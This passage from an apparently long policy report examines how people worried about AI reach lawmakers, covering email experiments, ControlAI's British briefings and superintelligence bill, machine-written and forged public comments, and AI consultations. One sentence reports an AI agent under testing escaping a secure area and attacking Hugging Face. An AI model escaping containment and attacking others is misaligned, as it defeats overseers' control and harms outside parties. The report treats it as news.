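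The experiment reveals little about how offices treat a worried constituent. The sender was a think tank that offered a free service and asked only for some of the office's time. A company or trade association could send much the same email. A constituent who writes about losing control of AI has a vote in the district, unlike the think tank, but usually wants the legislator to act. Also, none of the six emails focused on loss of control or extinction.

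A click also doesn't show an office's position on policy. An intern may have clicked out of curiosity, or a legislator who opposed regulation may have wanted to know what its supporters were saying. Of the five steps from a worry to a decision, the experiment tested only whether an office notices a message, not whether beliefs or votes change.

The experiment was part of *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022), a larger study of who set the early American agenda on AI. Schiff also compared what federal policymakers, the media and the public were saying about AI. He found that experts mostly drove the agenda, and that the public didn't seem to play a key role in drawing attention to AI's ethical implications or in shaping solutions. This suggests that lawmakers didn't take up AI mainly because citizens asked them to. The study predates ChatGPT, which made AI familiar to most people, so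 the public may have more influence now.

### Whose story it is

A constituent, unlike a think tank, can write about her own life. *The power of lived experience in optimizing US policymakers' engagement* (2024) reports five experiments testing whether such stories affect how lawmakers engage with research on substance use. Elizabeth Long and colleagues at Penn State emailed lawmakers fact sheets with or without a personal story, then counted how often recipients opened the email, clicked on the fact sheet or replied. The p-values in the table give the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the story had no effect.

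| Trial | Story in the email | Compared with an email without a story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The sender's own experience of substance use | More clicks (p = 0.049) |
| 2 | The sender's reasons for studying substance use | More clicks (p = 0.012) |
| 3 and 4 | Someone else's experience | Fewer opens, clicks and replies (p < 0.001) |
| 5 | An experience of substance use, sent by the person who wrote the story | More replies (p = 0.002) |
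| 5 | An experience of substance use, sent by the fact sheet's author | More replies (p = 0.028) |

Long and colleagues conclude that lawmakers generally engage more when senders tell their own stories. Long suggests in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) that a story told on someone else's behalf may seem inauthentic.

The evidence that other people's stories can backfire is stronger than the evidence that one's own story helps. Five trials with three outcomes each make at least 15 comparisons, so one or two false positives would be unsurprising even if stories had no effect. A simple correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 15, to about 0.003. The extra clicks in the first two trials don't meet that threshold. The losses in trials 3 and 4 do, as do the extra replies in trial 5 when people sent their own stories.

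Trial 5 also complicates the explanation about authenticity. The fact sheet's author was passing on another person's story, yet those emails got more replies than the control, whereas similar emails in trials 3 and 4 got fewer. Small differences in wording could explain this. Offices also can't see the story until they open the email, so the subject line and sender's name probably explain some of the difference in opens.

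In each trial, between 5,946 and 11,212 emails went to federal and state policymakers whom the Penn State team had identified as "legislative champions" on substance use because of their public statements or legislative work. Legislators who have never thought about the subject might react differently, and most legislators know less about advanced AI than these recipients did about addiction.

Stories were less effective in other experiments. *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy* reports a trial in Canada's Northwest Territories that added personal stories to invitations to a policy briefing. The stories didn't increase replies, and policymakers who got the plain invitation were more likely to attend. Severe flooding, which kept many elected officials busy with evacuations, may explain some of these results. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021) found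 that stories could reduce state legislators' support for the childcare policies the stories were meant to promote. A story could make an office more likely to open an email but a legislator less likely to agree with it.

People who worry about losing control of AI rarely have a personal story to tell, unlike a parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot. They do have more to write about than in 2021. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). But that isn't their own story unless they work at one of those companies. They can still explain how they came to worry, which is closest to what the researchers did in trial 2, though the researchers' expertise may have helped.

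### ControlAI's emails and briefings in Britain

The most detailed figures on messages about advanced AI come from ControlAI. The nonprofit wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, by which it means AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. In Britain, it asks politicians to sign a statement that cites experts' warnings of extinction and calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. According to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security".

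ControlAI seeks politicians' signatures through briefings by its staff and messages that its subscribers send with an online tool. In an assessment published on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author report that 125 politicians had signed by May 5, 2026, sixteen months after the outreach began. Of these, 93 sat in the UK Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author estimate led to 5 to 10 of the signatures. Staff had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters when they met ControlAI later signed.

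Dividing 10,000 emails by 5 to 10 supporters gives 1,000 to 2,000 emails per supporter, compared with about two briefings per supporter. On its main web page, *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI credits its British support partly to "thousands of messages from people like you". lgonza estimates that these messages account for 4% to 8% of that support.

The emails look less wasteful when measured in hours. Three full-time staff working 150 hours a month for sixteen months would work 7,200 hours. If 48.5% of 160 meetings produced a signature, that work yielded about 78 signatures, or one for every 92 hours. At five minutes per email, the emails would have taken 83 to 167 hours for each supporter. These numbers are rough, since the staff also did other work and a ready-made email may take only a minute. But a signature may have taken about as much human effort by either route, and the main difference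 for ControlAI is that it has to pay its staff.

Neither ratio shows what one more email or one more briefing would achieve. The politicians in the meetings had agreed to spend 45 minutes hearing about the dangers of AI, so they were probably already more sympathetic than average. The emails also went to politicians who would never have agreed to a meeting. If, for example, only one in four of the politicians ControlAI approached accepted a briefing, 48.5% of those briefed would be about 12% of those approached.

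The two methods also reach different people. Members of the House of Lords have no constituents, so a tool for writing to one's representative is of little use for reaching them. About 46 of the signatories were members of the House of Commons. If the 5 to 10 supporters credited to emails were all MPs, they make up about 11% to 22% of that group, compared with 4% to 8% of all signatories.

Credit is also hard to divide when an MP gets both emails and a briefing. A dozen messages from constituents may persuade the MP to accept the meeting, and the signature is then credited to the briefing. Or ControlAI's emails may arrive after the briefing and remove a last doubt. The range of 5 to 10 is someone's judgment about what moved each politician, and the politicians themselves may not know.

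lgonza and the co-author, who made this judgment, are not independent of ControlAI. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found and which collaborates with ControlAI. Their data came largely from ControlAI, which could comment on the draft, and they conclude that funding its outreach is likely to be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They disclose all this and invite criticism. Their conflict of interest is a reason to expect a flattering account of the briefings, but it gives them no obvious reason to play down the emails, which are also ControlAI's work.

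ControlAI could get better evidence by copying the New Hampshire experiment and asking subscribers to write to a random half of the roughly 600 MPs who haven't signed. The experiment would probably miss an effect as small as five to ten supporters among 650 MPs. That is about one percentage point, and if signing rose from 1% to 2%, the standard error with 300 MPs in each group would also be about one point. Comparing how many MPs accept a briefing would be more likely to detect an effect, because more MPs are likely to accept one than to sign.

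### What happens in a briefing

Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British politicians for ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025, and about one in three signed. García Martínez estimates in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80% to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staff member thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". An MP's three to five staff spend much of their time on constituents' problems, so they rarely have time to study AI.

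This helps explain the advantage of a meeting over an email. A politician who believes that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous can say so, and the adviser can respond. Briefers also bring a list of the scientists and company leaders who signed the 2023 warning about extinction, because politicians take those names more seriously than an advocate's word. In replies to readers, García Martínez adds that politicians' personal backgrounds, such as experience with regulation or technology, affected the conversation more than their party did.

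Politicians also learn about public opinion in these meetings, but ControlAI chooses what they see. García Martínez shows them a YouGov poll, commissioned with ControlAI, in which 87% of people supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. According to this account, politicians engage more when they see that an issue matters to their constituents. A company can also bring a poll with a different question. Several MPs and their staff said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and those firms also met ministers far more often than ControlAI did.

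### Letter writing in earlier British campaigns

Mass letter writing can influence Parliament, though ControlAI's ratio of emails to supporters might suggest it is a poor way to do so. lgonza's comparison with earlier campaigns includes a striking success, the Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs to demand a climate law. The table shows that campaign alongside three others.

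| Campaign | What it wanted politicians to support | Main method | Politicians signed up | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | Statement on superintelligent AI | Briefings | 125, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months |
| Zero Hour | Climate and nature bill | Pressure from constituents | 246, of whom 192 were MPs | About 5.5 years |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on EU membership | Public pressure and local referendums | 87 MPs | About 12 months |
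| The Big Ask | Binding climate law | Mass letter writing and a coalition | 412 MPs | 3.5 years |

The Big Ask had about 485 letter writers for each MP who signed. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign launched, and the bill became law in 2008.

The Big Ask had advantages that a campaign about superintelligence lacks. Most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem, more than 100 organizations joined the coalition, and Friends of the Earth had at least 120 staff, compared with ControlAI's 9 to 15. The MPs also signed an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that commits them to very little. The campaign shows that mass letter writing can accompany a major change in policy, though the letters may not have caused the law.

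lgonza considers ControlAI's recruitment at or near the fastest of the campaigns compared. That depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Among MPs alone, ControlAI and Zero Hour each gained about three a month, although Zero Hour relied on constituents and had fewer parliamentary staff. Zero Hour also had the easier subject, since Parliament had already declared a climate emergency.

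### What followed in Parliament

Two debates in the House of Lords followed ControlAI's early briefings. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, with support from 11 MPs in three parties. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* explains that the proposal would let a minister order data centers to shut down in an AI emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

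Sobel went further on September 8 with a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, backed by criminal penalties. ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, which notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill. The government refused, saying the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The Commons set the bill's second reading for November 13.

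A ban is a much bigger request than the regulation in ControlAI's statement, so the letter suggests that many supporters in Westminster will do more than sign the statement. But about 46 MPs is only 7% of the Commons. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP who signed the statement, also secured a debate on regulating advanced AI for November 19. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes it as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber. Such debates put an issue on the record and oblige a minister to respond, but they don't bind the government.

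ControlAI helped write both the amendment and the bill, so it can reasonably claim a large part in them. Its subscribers' influence is less clear. Their emails may have helped recruit a few supporters, but a small professional staff chose the proposals and found the politicians to introduce them.

### Calls and emails to Congress

American campaigns have published less about their results. In September 2026, 5 Calls, a nonprofit that helps people phone their representatives, offered scripts on 52 issues, two of them about AI. One script supported the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill. The other, *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*, let callers choose one to three of six requests, including support for that bill, a ban on superintelligence, hearings, and oversight of data centers' use of land, water and energy.

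Six options allow 41 combinations of requests, so two callers using the same script could ask for entirely different things. An office that tallies calls by bill would struggle to add up these calls. The script for a single bill is closer to the calls in Michigan, where everyone asked for a yes vote. 5 Calls also tells people who reach voicemail to leave their full address so that the office will count them, which is sensible given how offices check whether callers are constituents. The script comes with no count of how many people have used it.

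ControlAI says that it helps tens of thousands of people contact their representatives, but that figure covers several countries. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about three-quarters of them in the United States. That is about 150,000 people, or 345 in each House district. British subscribers sent about one email for every five people on the list. If American subscribers wrote at the same rate, an average House office would get roughly 69 emails. That is more than the 46 personal letters a year estimated earlier, but staff would probably treat many of the emails as form letters.

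Congressional offices rarely publish tallies of their mail, so outsiders can't check such estimates against what arrived. ControlAI's meetings are easier to count. lgonza reports that the group briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with little more than one full-time employee assigned to the work. An office may learn more about its constituents' concern from one meeting with an adviser than from letters, even if 69 subscribers in the district write.

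## Letters and replies written by machines

A legislator can learn from a poll whether constituents are uneasy about AI. A letter is also evidence that the issue matters to the writer, because most people take the time to write only about subjects they care about. Few voters treat AI as a top issue, so this is the evidence that people worried about advanced AI most need to supply. Letters are weaker evidence when software can write them in seconds, even if every one comes from a real constituent.

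### Why effort makes a letter informative

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much a letter should change an office's view of the person who sent it. In odds form it is:

odds that the writer cares strongly, after the letter = odds before the letter × (share of strongly concerned people who write ÷ share of weakly concerned people who write)

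Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of residents care strongly about AI risk, so the odds that a randomly chosen resident does are 1 to 9. If 5% of strongly concerned residents write and 0.1% of other residents do, the first group is 50 times as likely to write. The odds that someone who writes is strongly concerned are then 50 to 9, a probability of about 85%. If a campaign's one-click tool raises the two rates to 10% and 2%, the ratio drops to 5 and the probability to about 36%.

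The table applies these rates to 10,000 residents. In the last row, somebody also sends 500 letters in the names of residents picked at random.

| Situation | Strongly concerned people named on a letter | Other people named on a letter | Ratio | Letters | Share naming a strongly concerned person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People write for themselves | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 59 | 85% |
| One-click tool | 10% | 2% | 5 | 280 | 36% |
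| One-click tool and 500 forgeries | 15% | 7% | about 2 | 780 | 19% |

The tool doubles the number of strongly concerned people who write, from 50 to 100, but it also brings in 180 letters from people who care much less. The number of letters also becomes a poorer guide to how widespread strong concern is. If twice as many residents cared strongly, the office would get 83% more letters without the tool and only 29% more with it.

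Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, argues in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that public engagement depends on some friction, and asks, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?"

Offices could once easily recognize low-effort letters because form letters used the same text. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, received 21.7 million comments on its internet rules. Only 6% were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total. An AI model can reword every copy, so form letters no longer have to share the same text.

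### A test with GPT-3

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether legislative offices would treat machine-written letters differently from human-written ones. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and the researchers used these to train GPT-3, OpenAI's most advanced language model at the time, to write more. They emailed 32,398 letters, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and compared the reply rates.

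Legislators answered 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of the machine-written ones. The gap is small, but chance is an unlikely explanation for it. If half the emails were of each kind, the formula used earlier for reply rates gives the gap a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. If offices ignored every email they recognized as machine-written and treated the rest like the human-written ones, they recognized only about 11% of the machine-written emails.

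The results varied by issue. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy. GPT-3 did slightly better on education, though chance could explain the difference. It did about four points worse on policing, taxes and reproductive rights.

A weakness of Kreps and Kriner's experiment is that the students were not writing as constituents with a real concern, so both kinds of email were artificial. The experiment showed that GPT-3 could imitate a student posing as a constituent, but a real constituent might have been harder to match. Most of the failures to reply also had nothing to do with AI, since offices ignored more than 80% of the students' emails as well.

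Some legislators explained their suspicions after the researchers revealed the study. According to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, several ignored emails from people who didn't identify themselves as local, and some knew their districts well enough to notice an unfamiliar name. One said his constituents "write like they talk", so formal emails looked like spam. Others noticed mistakes, such as a "Rebecca Johnson" who called herself a single father.

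Even people who know about the study have trouble telling letters written by people from letters written by machines. Brookings and The New Republic both print the openings of two letters against gun control, one by a student and one by GPT-3, but they disagree about which is which.

### What newer models change

Current models rarely make mistakes like Rebecca Johnson's. They can write casually, mention a local road and keep a writer's politics consistent, so most of the clues that legislators relied on in 2020 are gone. A writer's name and address are still useful clues, but a campaign with a list of residents can supply both. The two-point gap that Kreps and Kriner found would probably be smaller with a current model.

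Offices have also become more suspicious since 2020, when few people had used a chatbot. The legislator Kevin McCabe complains that a constituent can generate a 2,500-word rebuttal in thirty seconds, while a careful answer may take hours because every claim needs checking. McCabe will still answer people who disagree with him, but he wants their "actual thoughts" in their own words and won't treat "machine-generated political manifestos" as genuine engagement.

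Suspicion that letters were written by machines could do more damage than the machine-written letters do. An office that can't tell which letters took effort has reason to discount them all, including those from people who spent an evening writing. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, set out to study such indirect effects, including what happens when people know that AI may have drafted a message.

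### Forged and mass-produced comments

Several campaigns in 2025 and 2026 sent officials messages that the people named as senders say they never wrote, or that reviewers thought were written by AI. Using someone's name without permission and using AI to write are separate practices, and there is much better public evidence of the unauthorized use of names than of AI writing.

| Decision | Messages | Evidence of misused names | Evidence of AI writing |
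| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Southern California rules on gas appliances, 2025 | More than 20,000 | Three of five people who answered a check knew nothing of their emails | The firm sells AI tools but denies using them here |
| Bay Area air pollution rules | 85 obtained by a watchdog | At least 10 sent without consent | The platform advertises AI |
| New Mexico permit for an AI data center, 2026 | Letters of support | Residents of three cities say their names were misused | Not part of the allegation |
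| Federal rule on retirement savings, 2026 | More than 12,000 | Some named dead people | Five templates, which need no AI |
| Federal firearms form, 2026 | Over 1,800 a day at the peak, up from about 1,000 | No named victims reported | Reviewers saw signs of it in nearly all the extra comments |

The most prominent case is from Southern California, where the regional air quality board was considering fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board usually got only a handful of comments on any item. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that a public affairs consultant used the advocacy firm CiviClick to generate more than 20,000 emails against the plan. The board rejected the plan 7 to 5.

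That headline overstates what the investigation established. The article itself says it is unclear how the campaign used AI, and CiviClick's chief executive denies that it did, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. The evidence of forgery is that the agency contacted about 175 of the senders, and three of the five who replied knew nothing about the emails. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of forgeries could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick says it approached more than half a million people, so 20,000 emails would be a response rate of about 4%, which a genuine one-click campaign could achieve.

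The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and two changed votes would have reversed the result. But nearly 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a court challenge to any penalties on gas appliances.

The smaller Bay Area campaign provides firmer evidence of forgery. According to the Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group that wants an investigation, the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 of 85 emails to board members (about 12%) were sent without the named sender's consent. The true share may be higher, because the Chronicle may not have reached everyone.

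AI companies have a direct interest in the New Mexico case, which concerns an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data center campus for Oracle and OpenAI. *New Mexico residents say their names used without permission* (Bowling, 2026) reported the first complaints about letters supporting the permit. The state's attorney general opened an investigation in July, according to KANW (2026), a public radio station. The case matters whether or not AI wrote the letters, because a false letter of support could offset a real one from a neighbor who fears the project.

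The federal comments on retirement savings show that a forger needs little technology. They supported a plan to let retirement accounts invest more in private companies and cryptocurrency. The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People*, summarizing a Bloomberg investigation, says that nearly the same number of comments arrived each day for a week, and that comments using the same template differed only in the name. An AI model could have varied the wording and the timing, which might have made the comments much harder for Bloomberg to find.

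The firearms case is weaker. A surge of comments supported making transgender people list their sex assigned at birth on firearms paperwork. Despite the word "caught" in its headline, Raw Story's *MAGA fan caught running a massive — and 'clearly fraudulent' — anti-trans bot campaign* (2026) acknowledges that identifying the person may be impossible.

These cases came to light because something went wrong, so they can't show how common such campaigns are or how often they work. A campaign that officials notice may hurt its own side. County commissioners in Forsyth County, North Carolina, grew suspicious of hundreds of emails supporting a gas pipeline, and Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired* (2025) calls the effort a failure. Bowling also reported that New Mexico's environment department ordered a public hearing on the permit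 after the complaints.

Organized interests can also produce a lot of mail on AI without forging anything. Tech Policy Press' *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* cites a report that Build American AI, a pro-industry group, spent more than half a million dollars on advertisements to collect contact details for 500,000 to 1,000,000 supporters. That is about 1,150 to 2,300 people per House district, compared with roughly 345 on ControlAI's list. Many may have only a slight interest in AI, but that matters less when sending a message takes one click.

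### AI on the office's side of the desk

The offices that receive this mail have also begun to use AI. The US House made 40 ChatGPT licenses available in 2023, and the British Parliament has run a pilot in which some MPs use Microsoft Copilot to summarize reports and correspondence.

AI could help worried constituents most by sorting their mail. A language model could group emails about losing control of AI that staff would have filed under different tags, and record what each writer wants. But it could make mistakes that nobody notices, or let large numbers of reworded form letters dominate its summary. An office would have to compare some summaries with the original letters to detect these errors.

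Replies have attracted more research. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) summarizes two experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch on whether AI-written replies make people trust a legislator. In the first, participants read several replies to a constituent and judged whether "the legislator can be trusted". Some replies came from a person with AI support, some from AI with strong human oversight and some from AI alone. For comparison, participants also saw either an ordinary human-written reply or generic boilerplate. The researchers told only some participants which replies AI had drafted.

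Boilerplate replies earned little trust, and AI replies earned more, particularly when a human was involved. The second experiment compared relevant AI replies with poor, irrelevant ones, because models then were more prone to errors. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, says in a description of Kreps's research that the findings point to the importance of disclosure and human accountability.

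Many constituents get boilerplate replies, which are not hard to improve on. The GovLab raises the more serious concern of whether better replies will make politicians any more willing to listen. AI also makes it easier to tailor replies to the constituent's views, as the senators in Grose's experiment did. A model with a member's whole record could do this for every letter about AI.

British MPs disagree about whether they should use AI tools for constituents' letters. The Labour MP Mike Reader made the news in 2025 when a fellow train passenger photographed him using ChatGPT to refine a reply. In PoliticsHome's *I use AI as an MP*, he says he gets more than 500 emails a week and uses a closed system that has information about his policies and "red lines". A person checks and edits every reply.

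In PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*, Labour MP Charlotte Nichols worries about where constituents' sensitive information would go, and thinks that checking everything AI produces sounds like "more work, not less". Conservative MP Ben Obese-Jecty says that relying on ChatGPT for replies "makes a mockery" of an MP's role.

Nichols's point about privacy is strongest for casework, which can involve medical or immigration records. A letter about AI policy usually contains less private information, and the alternative to an AI draft is often a standard script. Reader's approach seems reasonable for such letters, provided the person who checks the draft has also read the letter and recorded what it asks for.

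### Whether AI helps unheard people write

The effort of writing a letter reflects education, confidence and free time as well as concern. A night-shift worker who writes poor English may care more about AI than a retired lawyer and still never send a letter. In mySociety's British sample, letters about policy came mainly from less deprived areas. An AI model can turn a few spoken sentences into a clear letter, which could make the mail more representative.

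AI help could even make letters a better sign of strong concern. Suppose that 1% of strongly concerned people who find writing difficult send a letter, compared with 0.1% of weakly concerned people. The first group is then 10 times as likely to write. If AI help raises the first rate to 5% and leaves the second unchanged, the first group becomes 50 times as likely to write. Whether AI makes letters more or less informative therefore depends on who it leads to write. Someone who opens a chatbot and explains her fears has already shown some concern, but a campaign that sends a finished message to half a million people removes that step.

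AI tools may not reach the people who need them most. Early survey research from 2023, published by Purdue University, found that even with easy AI tools, politics was still out of reach for many people who had historically lacked opportunities to tell politicians what they thought. Far more people use AI now, but knowing how to write a letter doesn't make someone believe that writing is worthwhile.

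Officials' suspicion could also cancel out the benefit. McCabe's signs of machine writing include vocabulary that doesn't match the named author's education or background. That test would flag someone with little schooling who sincerely asked AI for help, but not a lawyer who did the same.

### Possible checks

Software that detects AI writing is a poor solution. Kreps and Kriner wrote in 2023 that such tools could be almost 90% accurate. If 10% of an office's mail is machine-written and a tool correctly classifies 90% of the machine-written letters and 90% of the human ones, half of the letters it flags will be by people. Detection also doesn't show whether a machine-written letter expresses a real constituent's view.

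California has tried to address that distinction in law. Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, passed both chambers without a vote against it, as LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records, and the governor signed it on September 30, 2026. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems don't count as members of the public under the state's laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking. The law forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a person has contacted a government agency. People may still use AI to take part themselves, as long as they keep to roughly the volume an ordinary person could manage.

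Allowing personal use protects the people whom AI helps, including disabled people. But the ban applies only to forgers who use AI, so it wouldn't by itself cover fixed templates like those in the retirement comments. Agencies may also use tools that check for AI content. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes the tools required under existing law as detecting AI in images, audio and video. Such tools would be little help with emails. The analysis also reports that the First Amendment Coalition, which opposes the bill, fears an agency could declare a real person to be an AI and ignore them.

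Address checks are cheap and catch letters from invented constituents, but they can't detect forgeries that use a real resident's details. An office could also ask a random sample of writers whether they sent their letters. If 10% of letters were forged, 30 answers would give a 96% chance of finding at least one forgery. To measure the share of forgeries to within ten points, the office would need about 96 answers. At the Southern California agency's response rate, it would have to contact nearly 3,400 people to get them, so it would do better to phone.

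The agency is considering human verification for every comment, which would stop more forgeries but deter some real people. Planners interviewed by Planning Magazine suggest lighter checks, such as asking for a ZIP code, because people worry about what happens to their data.

Kreps and Kriner recommend that legislators rely more on district polls and town meetings. A random-sample poll reaches people who would never write. With 400 respondents, its margin of error would be about five points, small enough to detect a large majority for AI safety standards. It could also ask whether AI is among respondents' top two issues, which would replace some of the evidence that letters used to provide. But a poll helps only if legislators look at it, and few did in Kalla and Porter's study. Town meetings favor people with a free evening, and an interest group can encourage its supporters to attend, though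 it has to find real people willing to go.

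## Government consultations on AI

In a public consultation, the government publishes questions or a draft policy, sets a deadline and collects answers from anyone who sends one. Most letters to officials are unsolicited, so a person worried about AI has to hope that staff will file hers under the right subject. A consultation avoids this problem because the government has already chosen the subject. She still depends on what officials do with her answer, and their legal duties vary with the kind of consultation.

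### What agencies owe the people who comment

American law has its strictest consultation requirements for binding rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency issuing a regulation generally has to publish a proposal, invite "data, views, or arguments" from the public, and consider the responses before finalizing the rule. Courts interpret the act as requiring agencies to respond to significant comments and explain their decisions, and they have overturned rules that lacked an explanation. An agency can reject the comments it receives, but it takes a legal risk if it ignores a serious objection.

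An agency that issues a request for information has no duty to answer the comments it receives. It usually issues the request before it has proposed a rule, and the result is often a report or plan that binds nobody outside government. A commenter who gets no answer therefore has no rule to challenge in court. The Biden administration's 2024 inquiry into open AI models and the Trump administration's 2025 request for ideas for an AI Action Plan were both of this kind.

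In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to comments on binding rules. They collected 42.3 million comments that federal agencies received between 2016 and 2026, and used language models to match them with agencies' responses and with changes in the rules. They could link only about 18% of comments to a response, but the Federal Communications Commission alone received 30.6 million comments, many of them copies from mass campaigns, which probably lowers that share. When they grouped near-identical comments, between 27% and 87% of the groups got a response, depending on the agency. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%.

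Wording from some comments also appeared in the rules. When an agency modified a provision, the new text shared wording with 11% of the comments on that provision. For newly added provisions, the figure was 26%. These figures exclude comments on provisions that the agency left unchanged, which were about half of the provisions proposed. Shared wording also doesn't prove that the agency took it from the comment. Still, a person who comments on a proposed rule has a fair chance of a substantive reply, which is more than most people who write to Congress about AI can expect.

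### Three governments ask about AI

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares consultations on AI in the United States, Australia and Colombia, none of which was about a binding rule. It classifies each commenter, whether a person or an organization, by how they described themselves. Australia received 510 submissions but published only 447, so the table excludes the rest.

| Who commented | United States | Australia | Colombia |
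| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | 241 | 161 | 1 |
| Companies | 30 | 106 | 18 |
| Trade associations | 9 | 30 | Not listed separately |
| Universities and think tanks | 25 | 66 | 42 |
| Nonprofits | 17 | 65 | 3 |
| Government bodies | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Other | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Total | 326 | 447 | 73 |

Individuals made up 74% of commenters in the United States and 36% in Australia. Colombia's count of one individual is misleading because its form asked people which sector they worked in. A professor commenting on her own behalf would be counted under academia there, but probably as an individual in the United States.

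Aaronson and Moreno emphasize how few people took part. The United States received about one comment per million residents and Australia about one per 50,000. A good national poll also reaches only a tiny share of the population, so the bigger problem is that commenters select themselves, as people in opt-in survey panels do.

The governments did little to reach people who weren't already following the subject. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, ran the American inquiry. It covered models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that determine how the model responds. NTIA's head announced the inquiry in a speech at a Washington think tank. The agency gave people five weeks to answer 52 questions and sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

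Colombia's science ministry allowed nine days for comments on its draft AI roadmap. It had released the draft two days earlier but didn't attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Australia's industry department did much more. It published a discussion paper, accepted submissions for two months, and held 11 roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. An official report on Robodebt, an unlawful automated system for reclaiming welfare payments, came out during the consultation and may have made Australians more willing to take part.

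### Evidence that anyone used the comments

Only Australia explained in any detail what it had done with the answers. Its interim response, published about five months after the consultation closed, cited particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual. It also linked calls for specialist oversight to the creation of a temporary expert group.

Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed. The ministry told Moreno that its staff had carefully analyzed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but Aaronson and Moreno found that the roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes as coming from the public. They also report that NTIA acknowledged its consultation without showing how the comments had influenced its conclusions. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025), a separate study of the American case, describes Aaronson's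 attempt to ask the agency about this. NTIA arranged a discussion with its staff and then canceled it.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, since they describe how its consultation influenced the expert group. For the United States, they show that NTIA gave commenters poor feedback, but the agency could have used the comments without saying so. Six days before the deadline, its head said the agency had already learned to compare the risks of open models with risks that exist anyway, which Aaronson takes as a sign that it was listening. NTIA's final report credited open models with many benefits, as most commenters had. The comments may have influenced the agency, or it may have held that view from the start.

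### Citizens who don't share the public's worries

The American inquiry suggests that officials would not necessarily hear more public worry about AI if they listened less to companies. According to Aaronson, individuals sent about six times as many comments as companies and trade associations combined, and most of these individuals supported open models. A third of the individuals were anonymous, and many of those strongly favored openness.

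Aaronson contrasts this with a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people, in which 23% supported "open sourcing powerful AI models", 47% opposed it and 30% didn't know. Before asking, the pollsters explained both sides of the debate, including the fear that bad actors could use open models to build biological weapons. A vivid argument like that can sway people who have never thought about the subject. Even so, an official who read only the comments would have badly misjudged what the public thought.

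The likely explanation is that people who build or use open models had a reason to write. Aaronson found that most commenters who gave their names had a direct stake in the question and that few consumers took part. Parents who are uneasy about AI have probably never heard of model weights or of a federal request for comment about them.

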